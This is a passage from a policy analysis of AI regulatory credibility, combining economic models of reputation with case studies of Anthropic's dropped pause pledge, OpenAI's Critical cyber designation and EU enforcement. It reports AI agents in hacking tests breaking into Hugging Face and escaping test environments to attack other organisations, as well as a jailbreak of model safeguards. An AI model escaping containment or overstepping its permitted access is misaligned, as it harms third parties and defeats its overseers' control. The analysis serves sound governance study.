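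The models also assume that the same policymaker faces the same problem indefinitely. Governments change, and some reverse their predecessors' rules, as happened to the US executive order. Kydland and Prescott noted that a new administration with different priorities changes expectations immediately. Suppose an official has an even chance of still being in office for the next major decision, and would give that decision a weight of 0.9 if certain to remain. The effective weight is 0.45, just above the 0.43 needed to hold firm against Saltmarsh. If the chance is one in three, the weight falls to 0.3 and the official gives way. A statute helps because a new government can change it only through the legislature, but officials can still enforce it with less determination.

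Reputation also fails if everyone thinks one decision matters far more than all later ones. A government that believes the next model will decide an economic or military contest has little reason to protect its credibility for the model after that. Economists can reasonably ignore this problem when they study yearly inflation, but it's harder to ignore for AI because some governments and companies talk about AI in those terms.

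An AI regulator that breaks its word, unlike a central bank, can also cause irreversible harm. A central bank can change course and wait for inflation to fall. If a regulator allows the release of a model that causes mass casualties, or whose weights spread across the internet, losing its reputation afterwards doesn't undo the harm. The threat of that loss may still deter the regulator, but a rule that works only by punishing breaches is a poor safeguard when a single breach could be disastrous.

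This makes the timing of a duty more important than it is in the inflation models. The law against building on the flood plain works because it applies before there are any houses to protect. A compute threshold can work the same way, since a legislature could use it to require security measures or an outside review of the training plan before training starts, when the government isn't yet tempted to rescue a finished product. Until there is a model to test, a capability threshold can only be applied using forecasts.

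Compute may still not be the better threshold overall. The theorem of Atkeson and colleagues favours the observable instrument when two instruments are equally tight, but compute is less tight than a good capability test. Nobody has measured how large that gap is, or how often governments would give way if outsiders couldn't check them. If a hacking test predicts real attacks far better than a FLOP count does, a regulator should use the test even if some of its decisions are harder to check. The regulator could make those decisions easier to check by publishing the pass mark and test conditions before the developer starts training.

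## Have governments and developers kept to the thresholds they announced?

Governments and companies began setting thresholds for frontier AI only in 2023, and few of these promises have yet been hard to keep. The record on those that have is mixed. The US government dropped its compute threshold, and Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause. The European Union postponed some of its AI rules but not those tied to compute. OpenAI slowed down at a threshold it had set, though perhaps not as much as it had promised.

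### The US executive order

Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It was the simplest of the main instruments and the first to be withdrawn. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than 15 months after President Biden signed it.

This retreat was public, and it seems to have had little to do with the threshold itself. The administration objected to its predecessor's AI policies in general, calling them "overreaching and harmful" in a later fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Kumar and Manning counted only two models above 10^26 in April 2025, so the threshold can't have burdened many companies by then. The order covered much more than large training runs, and the reporting duty ended along with the rest of it.

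The rule's legal form mattered more than its simplicity. A president can cancel an executive order alone, but the state thresholds are in statutes. Developers also had no reason to protest the revocation, because it freed them from a duty.

### The European postponement

Most of the EU AI Act's detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, which the Act identifies by their use, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force six days earlier, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them. The National Law Review and Mondaq describe the new timetable, and *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) gives the earlier date for AI built into products.

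| Duties | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including those above 10^25 FLOP | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system; labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
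| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

This retreat was as public as the American one. It also benefited the firms that had done least, since those that had prepared for August 2026 had spent the money 16 months earlier than necessary. A firm deciding when to prepare for December 2027 may well wait to see whether the date moves again.

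The duties tied to a compute threshold survived but those tailored to each use did not, which looks like evidence for simple rules. Similarly, the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine, which is easy to meet, started on time in August 2026. Existing systems got four more months to meet a harder duty due that month, marking content so that software can detect it.

But the compute threshold can't explain the whole difference, because the EU also left in place the duties that apply to every general-purpose model, whatever its training compute. And the duties above the threshold aren't simple, since assessing and reducing systemic risk is at least as open-ended as much of what the high-risk rules require. Simplicity could have protected these duties only by making it easy to decide whom they covered.

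Timing is another possible explanation. The general-purpose duties had applied for almost a year, so companies had already paid for some of the work and would have saved less from a delay. But timing can't fully explain it either, because the duty to tell people about AI systems hadn't started yet and still went ahead.

A lack of standards and guidance may have mattered more. Firms can't easily comply with a detailed duty until someone has written down what counts as compliance. Mondaq reports that the Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale, more than a year after the duties were originally due to start. Providers of general-purpose models could already rely on a code of practice. This explanation is largely compatible with the one based on simplicity, because a law that regulates hiring software, medical devices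 and toys separately needs more supporting documents than one that regulates a single kind of model.

The number of firms affected probably mattered too. The high-risk rules affect employers, banks, schools, police forces and manufacturers across Europe, while only about 30 models worldwide exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025. The amendment also extended concessions for small businesses to companies with up to 749 employees, so its drafters were clearly worried about the burden on ordinary firms. Raposo, who considers the original Act too demanding, notes that the amendment's supporters talked about simplification and European competitiveness. She thinks the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

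Lobbying's role is harder to determine. The amendment moved machinery out of the main high-risk regime and into rules for that sector. Machine makers would have asked for this change, but an official might also have chosen it to avoid regulating the same machine twice. The frontier developers are rich and got no delay, so money alone can't have decided the outcome. Callander also counted voters as a source of industry power, and by that measure European manufacturers are much stronger than American AI companies.

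The most likely explanations seem to be the number of firms and the unfinished guidance. Simplicity seems to have helped indirectly, because a high compute threshold covers few companies. A single amendment isn't enough evidence to separate these causes. But the EU was not simply retreating from AI regulation, since the same amendment gave the AI Office sole authority over many systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models.

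### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first framework of its kind from an AI company, in September 2023. Anthropic promised that if a model reached a stated level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, it would apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if the safeguards weren't ready.

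Anthropic followed its policy when the first demanding level applied. Anthropic (2026) reports that it activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025, including software that blocks dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. It also applied the safeguards when it couldn't tell whether a model had definitely passed a threshold.

Meeting the next levels would have been far more burdensome. On 24 February 2026, before reaching them, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which drops the pledge to pause. Firstpost reported that the company confirmed it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause".

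Anthropic's first reason was that its thresholds had turned out much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

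Anthropic also argued that it couldn't meet the higher levels alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company had hoped governments would act once models reached dangerous levels, but the political climate had turned against regulation. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but says this would have undermined the policy's intent.

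The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have meant stopping work. Williams and Freund report this as another of the company's justifications in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. A compute threshold would reduce this problem, since a company can't reinterpret its FLOP count as freely as an ambiguous biology test.

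Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on how firm the promise was. The original policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. The second version widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy. He accepted that people could easily have read the policy as a binding commitment to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

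One critic, commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the online forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

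Williams and Freund had never expected Anthropic to pause, so the change worried them less. This suggests the pledge had little credibility with well-informed readers. They still think dropping it makes a dangerous release more likely, because breaking an explicit promise would have attracted scrutiny. But if Anthropic was never going to pause, they prefer an honest policy to a pledge it would have used the exception to avoid. They also worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

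Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy divides the old commitments into those the company will keep regardless of what its competitors do, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections, and those it recommends to the whole industry. Under the old policy, Anthropic committed to strict future safeguards but could relax them if rivals did less. It now commits to weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. Version 3.0 did not remove any existing safeguards.

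In place of the pledge, Anthropic promises to publish a list of safety goals, which it describes as not binding, and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. Outsiders could learn more from these reports than from the old policy, because the reports also cover some models that only staff use and explain why the company decided to go ahead. But Anthropic chooses the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version. An outside reviewer has to examine a report only in a few circumstances.

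Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators who would be free to publish their findings. This could give outsiders a better view of the company. METR had no such freedom to publish when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol under its agreement with OpenAI. Constantin adds that much of what Amodei proposed had been law in the EU for more than a year.

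### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI didn't drop its threshold before reaching it. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit, without human help, previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

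For such a model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It also requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra, a model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra, was not involved, but soon afterwards OpenAI's tests suggested it might be Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) describe what the company did.

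| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in | Paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet new security requirements |
| 28 August | Restarted a large reinforcement-learning run it had held back for longer |
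| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical, and announced that its safeguards were good enough for release |

*Source: OpenAI.*

Whether OpenAI halted development as its framework required depends on when that duty began. On a lenient reading, it began only when OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical, and by then the company had stronger safeguards in place and no reason left to halt. On a stricter reading, it began on 7 August, when the company knew that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI still continued any work that met its new security requirements after that date. The framework requires extra safeguards for models forecast to reach the Critical level, but does not specify whether a company that "cannot rule out" the level must stop.

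The framework also lacks its most important standard. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but the posts of 7 August and 1 September mention no such update. The September post says the safeguards must stop criminals from using Astra for serious attacks and must detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself, but it doesn't specify how well they must do either.

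OpenAI published some of the evidence for its designation. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of exploiting known flaws. On a newer internal test with 20 recent flaws, it also found and used two that nobody had known about. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account. These are serious abilities, but an outsider can't judge from one browser and one operating system whether Astra can defeat "many" critical systems. The designation is still fairly believable, because OpenAI was admitting something that delayed and restricted its own product.

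OpenAI's claim that the safeguards were sufficient needs more checking, because that claim allowed it to release the model. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden hacking help, it refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the other 8.5 per cent got past this layer of protection. OpenAI has other layers, including monitoring that can stop an attack in progress, and it initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. Readers can't estimate the remaining risk from these facts, and the framework doesn't define how much risk would be too much.

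OpenAI also defines severe harm much more narrowly than the state laws define catastrophic risk. Its definition starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the states' starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A safeguard could therefore meet OpenAI's test and still leave a risk that is catastrophic under California law, although the company says its safety work also covers smaller harms.

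OpenAI's own staff made the decisions. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. In its August post, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing Astra, but none of them had a veto under the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) drew on a briefing by an OpenAI vice president to cover the designation, so it is not independent evidence that the company was right.

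OpenAI took its threshold seriously enough to delay a flagship model. Outsiders can confirm that it announced pauses and restrictions, but not that it did everything its framework required, partly because those requirements are imprecise.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on AI safety. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this.

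The quoted text has no compute threshold, no capability threshold and no penalty. It applies to the companies that signed it, which promise "robust" controls without saying how to tell whether controls are robust. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a method of testing. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The signatories agreed that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

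It's hard to break a promise this vague, or to prove that anyone has. If the hypothetical Saltmarsh signed the accord and hired a small consultancy to review its safety controls for two days a year, the consultancy might count as an independent external evaluator. Under the revoked executive order, by contrast, a company that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP without reporting it would plainly have broken the rule, even if only the government could have found out.

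The accord was also weaker than a step the administration had taken a few months before. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that in June Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their release. The law firm says the White House then appeared to change direction, towards letting companies police themselves.

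The accord has since become a little easier to check, because administration officials met the companies on 3 December and set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

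These dates are simple rules, and reporters can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is. Because each company sets its own standards, reporters have no similar way to check whether those standards are good enough.

### What so few cases can show

These cases can't show whether simple thresholds are easier to keep, because they differ in almost everything else, including who made the promise, what they would have had to give up to keep it, and whether the law backed it. The list also probably makes promises look weaker than they are, because it consists of cases that made the news. A company that applies its safeguards on time, as Anthropic did in May 2025, attracts less attention than one that drops a pledge.

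The president removed the executive order's threshold even though everyone could notice, so visibility alone does not guarantee that a simple, public threshold will last. In the economic models, visibility restrains a government only if people respond to a breach in a way that hurts it. The companies the order covered were better off without it, and the administration presented the repeal as an achievement.

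Simple rules did make it clear what had happened. Nobody disputes that the American threshold is gone or that the EU moved its high-risk deadline by 16 months, but people still disagree about whether Anthropic's pledge was ever binding and whether OpenAI halted when it should have. Voters, customers or a later government can respond to a retreat only if they can tell it has happened. A simple rule makes the retreat visible, but they still need a reason to respond.

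## What do developers learn about a regulator's aims from enforcement?

A regulator can keep a rule without enforcing it. The statute sets the maximum fine, but it doesn't show how willing officials are to impose it. Developers have to infer whether a regulator is strict or lenient from the cases it pursues and the ones it doesn't.

Developers can't easily infer a regulator's aims from its enforcement because the same action can have several causes. A regulator that allows a model's release may care little about safety, or it may have seen test results showing that the model is harmless. One that doesn't act on a breach may be lenient, short of staff or unaware of it. Developers who guess wrong either pay for safeguards the regulator won't require or skip ones it will.

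### What an ignored breach does to a reputation

Bayes' rule gives the logically consistent way to update a belief. Suppose developers think a new regulator is equally likely to be strict or lenient. A strict regulator acts on 60 per cent of breaches and a lenient one on 10 per cent. A developer then breaks a rule, everyone knows about it, and the regulator does nothing. A strict regulator would do nothing 40 per cent of the time and a lenient one 90 per cent, so the belief that this one is strict becomes

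(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

Suppose Saltmarsh, the hypothetical developer of Kestrel, can comply with the same rule for $10 million, or break it openly and risk a fine of $40 million. Its decision depends on how many earlier breaches the regulator has ignored:

| Known breaches ignored | Belief that the regulator is strict | Chance that it acts on the next breach | Fine Saltmarsh should expect |
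|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 35% | $14.0 million |
| 1 | 31% | 25% | $10.2 million |
| 2 | 16% | 18% | $7.3 million |
| 3 | 8% | 14% | $5.6 million |

Saltmarsh complies at first. After the regulator ignores one breach, Saltmarsh is nearly indifferent between complying and breaking the rule. After two, it saves money by breaking the rule, even if other companies committed both breaches.

If the regulator had acted on the first breach, developers' belief that it is strict would have risen to 86 per cent. One action changes the belief more than one silence because a lenient regulator rarely acts, but silences are more common. Averaged over action and silence, one public breach raises the belief to 64 per cent if the regulator is strict and lowers it to 36 per cent if it is lenient. Under a checkable rule, developers therefore recognise a lenient regulator as quickly, on average, as a strict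 one.

Outsiders learn more slowly when breaches are hidden. Suppose they think there was only a 30 per cent chance that anyone broke the rule this year. A year without enforcement then lowers their belief that the regulator is strict only to 46 per cent, and it takes about five such years to lower it as much as one unpunished public breach would. Their belief also moves less on average, to 53 per cent if the regulator is strict and 47 per cent if it is lenient. A lenient regulator therefore benefits from a rule that outsiders can't check, while a strict one has reason to want a rule that they can.

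A staff shortage makes it harder to infer a regulator's aims from its enforcement. Suppose a strict regulator can pursue only half the cases it would like to, and so acts on 30 per cent of breaches. If the regulator ignores a public breach, the estimated probability that it is strict then falls only to 44 per cent. The regulator might want to announce the shortage to protect its reputation, but Saltmarsh would then know from the start that the chance of action is just 20 per cent. The expected fine would be $8 million, so Saltmarsh would never comply.

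### Lenient regulators that act strict

These calculations treat the 60 and 10 per cent as fixed, but a regulator may behave differently if it knows developers are watching. Backus and Driffill (1985) studied this problem for central banks in *Inflation and Reputation*. A bank that doesn't much mind inflation has a reason to imitate one that does, because the public will then expect low inflation. Frankel and Kartik (2015) explain in *What Kind of Transparency?* that this pretence leads to lower inflation than if everyone knew the bank's real preferences.

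Suppose that acting on a breach causes a lenient AI regulator three units of political trouble, and that it gains one unit from each later decision at which developers still think it is strict. The regulator will act as long as more than three decisions remain, and stop near the end. Its enforcement produces real safety work in the meantime, but developers learn little from its early actions. If lenient regulators act on half of all breaches to appear strict, one action raises the probability developers assign to the regulator being strict from 50 per cent to only 55.

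The analogy is weak in one respect, because a central bank can show its dislike of inflation only by fighting inflation, while an AI regulator can choose easy cases. It could fine a company for a missing form and still let a dangerous model through. Developers should therefore learn more from a case in which the regulator had something to lose by acting, such as blocking a popular product.

Cukierman and Meltzer (1986) took a more favourable view of secrecy in *A Theory of Ambiguity, Credibility, and Inflation under Discretion and Asymmetric Information*. In their model, as in that of Atkeson and colleagues, random errors in money growth make it hard for the public to spot a deliberate surprise. The errors let the central bank save surprises for when they are worth most to it, without immediately losing its reputation. An AI regulator might similarly want to waive a test quietly so that hospitals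 can use a new model to defend themselves during a cyberattack, but the same secrecy would also hide a waiver for a well-connected company.

Faust and Svensson (2001), in *Transparency and Credibility*, distinguished between a central bank's goals and what it intends to do in a given year. In their model, the bank's goals change slowly, so people use this year's policy to predict next year's, and high inflation today damages the bank's reputation. If people could see the goals directly, they would no longer need to infer them from policy, and the bank would lose a reason for restraint. They found that society can be better off when people see the bank's intentions but not its goals.

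### Publishing the evidence or publishing the aims

Frankel and Kartik worked out why this happens. In their model, a central bank knows its own inflation target and a shock that affects how much inflation a given policy will cause. The public knows neither, and forms its expectations after seeing the policy. When the policy is loose, people have to decide whether the bank is offsetting a shock, in which case inflation won't rise, or wants more inflation.

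If people already know the bank's target, they put every change in policy down to shocks. Their expectations don't move, so the bank is more tempted to add some surprise inflation. They foresee this too, so average inflation ends up higher and output no better. Inflation exceeds the bank's own target by

γ · V(shock) / (V(shock) + V(target)),

where γ is the strength of the temptation and each V is a variance, a measure of how uncertain people are about that quantity. More uncertainty about the target lowers the excess, and more uncertainty about the shock raises it. With γ = 3 and each variance equal to 1, the results are these:

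| Situation | Average excess inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| People know the target but not the shock | 3 | 4.5 |
| People know neither | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| People know neither and see the policy only roughly | 2 | 2 |
| People know the shock | 0 | 0 |
| The bank itself doesn't know the shock | 0 | 0.5 |

*Calculated from the formulas of Frankel and Kartik; the third row adds an error with a variance of 1 to what people see.*

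In AI regulation, the nearest equivalent of the shock is a confidential test result. Suppose the European Commission agrees that a large model poses no systemic risk. If it publishes the test results, developers can see whether the evidence justified the decision. If it publishes only a general statement that it intends to be flexible, developers will expect leniency anyway, so the Commission loses nothing by making another lenient decision. On this argument, the Commission should publish its evidence and its decision, and has less reason to describe its aims.

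The bank in the last row of the table resembles a regulator that uses a simple threshold. It doesn't know about the shock, so it can't use the shock as cover to surprise anyone. Its loss of 0.5 comes from failing to adjust policy to events. Likewise, a regulator that looks only at FLOP has no confidential evidence to use as cover, though it will treat some harmless models as dangerous. Whether the bank does better without the information depends on how strong the temptation is. If γ were 1 instead of 3, the informed bank would lose about 0.13 and do better than the uninformed one.

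In Frankel and Kartik's model, secrecy about the bank's aims helps only because the bank can't commit itself. A legislature that could appoint officials with exactly the right preferences wouldn't need secrecy. When they changed the model so that the bank wants a particular level of output rather than as much as possible, uncertainty about the target also made output and inflation less stable, so a moderate amount of openness could be best.

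Frankel and Kartik's model also leaves out voters. People who want a stricter AI regulator can't vote for one if they don't know how lenient the present one is, so hiding its aims could keep a bad regulator in office. The model also assumes that the central bank's target changes for good economic reasons, whereas a regulator might just want to help a favoured company.

### When developers don't know what the law requires

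Even if developers know how strict a regulator is, they may not know what it will count as a breach. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) showed that this uncertainty can make people either too careful or not careful enough.

An invented case shows how both can happen. Suppose the right amount for Saltmarsh to spend on testing Kestrel is $10 million, and it will pay $20 million if a court decides it spent too little. If the law clearly requires $10 million, Saltmarsh spends exactly that. Suppose instead that the law requires only "reasonable care". Saltmarsh's lawyers think a court will probably set the required amount near $10 million, but their uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1 million. Saltmarsh minimises its expected cost by spending about $12 million, because the extra spending removes nearly all the risk of having to pay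 the $20 million. If the standard deviation is $4 million, it spends $14.7 million.

At a standard deviation of $8 million, Saltmarsh spends nothing, because the court's decision is so unpredictable that another million dollars of testing never reduces the expected penalty by a million. Moderate uncertainty causes overcompliance, meaning more caution than the law was meant to produce, while extreme uncertainty removes the incentive to be careful.

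A standard isn't necessarily bad for safety on this account, since legislators may welcome some extra caution. But they can't easily control how much caution they get, and the effect also depends on how strict developers think the regulator is. If Saltmarsh put the chance of any enforcement at 40 per cent, the expected penalty would fall to $8 million, and Saltmarsh would spend nothing even if it knew exactly what the standard required.

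### Learning from enforcement in other fields

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. They found that when regulators fined one plant, other plants in the same state broke the rules less often too. We would expect this if companies learn from each other's cases, as Saltmarsh does in the table. But the study observed only the plants' behavior, so it doesn't show what their managers thought.

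*Perceptions about Monetary Policy* (Bauer, Pflueger and Sunderam, 2024) estimates what rule professional forecasters thought the US Federal Reserve was following, based on how their interest-rate forecasts varied with their forecasts for the economy. Although the Federal Reserve is one of the world's most closely watched institutions, forecasters were still learning about it and changed their view of its rule over time, including after it surprised them.

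Both results apply only loosely to AI. State agencies can fine many similar plants for similar pollution, and the Federal Reserve makes several interest-rate decisions a year. AI regulators have made few decisions so far, and those concerned very different incidents. Developers have less to learn from, so each case may change their beliefs more, but they will find it harder to tell which features of a case mattered.

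### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was the US government's most forceful action towards a frontier developer in mid-2026, and it was not based on a published threshold. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, reports that the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers but kept others available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of US export-control powers of this kind.

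The order came after Amazon researchers found a way around a model's safeguards, but accounts of the problem differ. RANE says the method gave access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security, and that the White House worried about China's access. Anthropic said the researchers had bypassed the safeguards of Fable 5, according to MLex's summary of its statement in *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Greenberg Traurig reports that the company called the flaw narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written support for its position.

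The Commerce Department withdrew the order eighteen days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. Anthropic then began to restore Fable 5 gradually. The company said the government had cleared Mythos 5 for release to American organisations.

Other developers learned that the government could get a model off the market very quickly, even after release and despite great harm to its maker. By the reasoning above, this should greatly change their beliefs about the government, because a lenient one would hardly ever take such an action. The government's aim is less clear, since it might have given this order because it was worried about dangerous hacking abilities or because it was worried mainly about China. Worry about China fits the details somewhat better, since the order singled out foreigners and the clearance for Mythos 5 covered American organisations.

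A developer planning its next model should strengthen its safeguards if the government cares most about hacking, but identity checks may matter more if the government cares most about foreign access. Developers can't infer the government's main concern from the quick reversal either, because the government may have decided that it overreacted, or Anthropic may have satisfied its concerns.

In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic attributed the order to a "misunderstanding". ActuIA, an AI news site, reports that the company supported a government power to block unsafe models but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic also argued that if the government held every company to the same standard, nobody could release a new frontier model. It had an interest in saying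 so. But a company that doesn't know how serious a flaw has to be before the government acts, like Saltmarsh under a vague standard, may test too much or decide that more testing won't help.

### The AI Office's questions

European enforcement began more gently. The AI Office relied at first on technical discussions with developers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls a "first tool of choice". When discussion wasn't enough, the Office planned to use formal powers, including fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover and orders to restrict or recall a model.

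*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes some of the European Commission's enforcement powers. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand the same access that the developer's own employees have, including to the weights. It can tell the developer to switch off logging so that the company can't see what officials are testing. In an urgent case, if it has initial evidence of a breach and fears serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

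Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, took the Office's first formal requests for information as a sign that it now expected companies to have their documents ready. Until then, Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

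According to Mondaq, one set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the earlier discussions. This is close to a publicly known breach, because anyone can see that a summary is missing. If these companies still haven't published summaries a year from now and the Commission has fined nobody, other developers will quickly conclude that it doesn't intend to enforce the requirement.

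With the other set, on safety and security, even the choice of recipients is hard to interpret. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the Commission hadn't written to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. So rivals can't tell whether a developer that received no questions had satisfied the Commission or was already answering questions in private.

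Developers also learn little about a regulator's aims from requests for information, because lenient regulators send them too. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible investigation. Suppose a developer thinks a regulator is equally likely to be strict or lenient, and that a strict one would send such questions 90 per cent of the time and a lenient one 70 per cent. Receiving them would raise the developer's estimate of the chance that the regulator is strict from 50 per cent to only 56 per cent. If a strict regulator would impose a fine in 30 per cent of such cases and a lenient one in 3 per cent, a fine would raise the estimate from 50 per cent to 91 per cent.

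In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. Virkkunen told journalists that both companies had reported incidents as the AI Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

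Her remarks suggest real interest in the incidents, but developers also learn from them that the Commission may not discover a breach on its own. The signatories of an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), made a similar complaint. They said that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should become able to verify those claims, including claims about compute. They also wanted the Commission to move from requests to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market.

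By early December, the Commission was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The sources expected the proceedings to start that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only requests for information.

If the Commission does delay, developers will have at least four explanations to choose from:

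- It may be lenient.
- It may lack staff. Earlier in 2026, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, although Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies.
- It may doubt that the law applies. The AI Act exempts some research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it covers models that escape during testing. Bloomberg's sources think the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk.
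- It may want to avoid a dispute with the US government, which has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

Only the first explanation is about how much the Commission cares about safety, but all four make a fine less likely. A developer deciding how much to spend this year may not need to know which explanation is right. A developer planning for later years does, because the Commission can hire more staff or get a court ruling on research, whereas a lenient regulator will probably stay lenient until it has new leaders.

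The European Commission could narrow the possibilities by publishing the reasons and evidence for each decision, as Frankel and Kartik's argument suggests. But its procedural rules bar it from disclosing the parts of documents from its proceedings that contain business secrets, and test results on a frontier model will often contain some. It could still publish a summary that states, for example, which duty was at issue and why it closed the case.

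### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. A day earlier, leading companies had promised to police themselves in a White House accord (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). The FTC wants to know whether companies committed unfair or deceptive acts or harmed consumers (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

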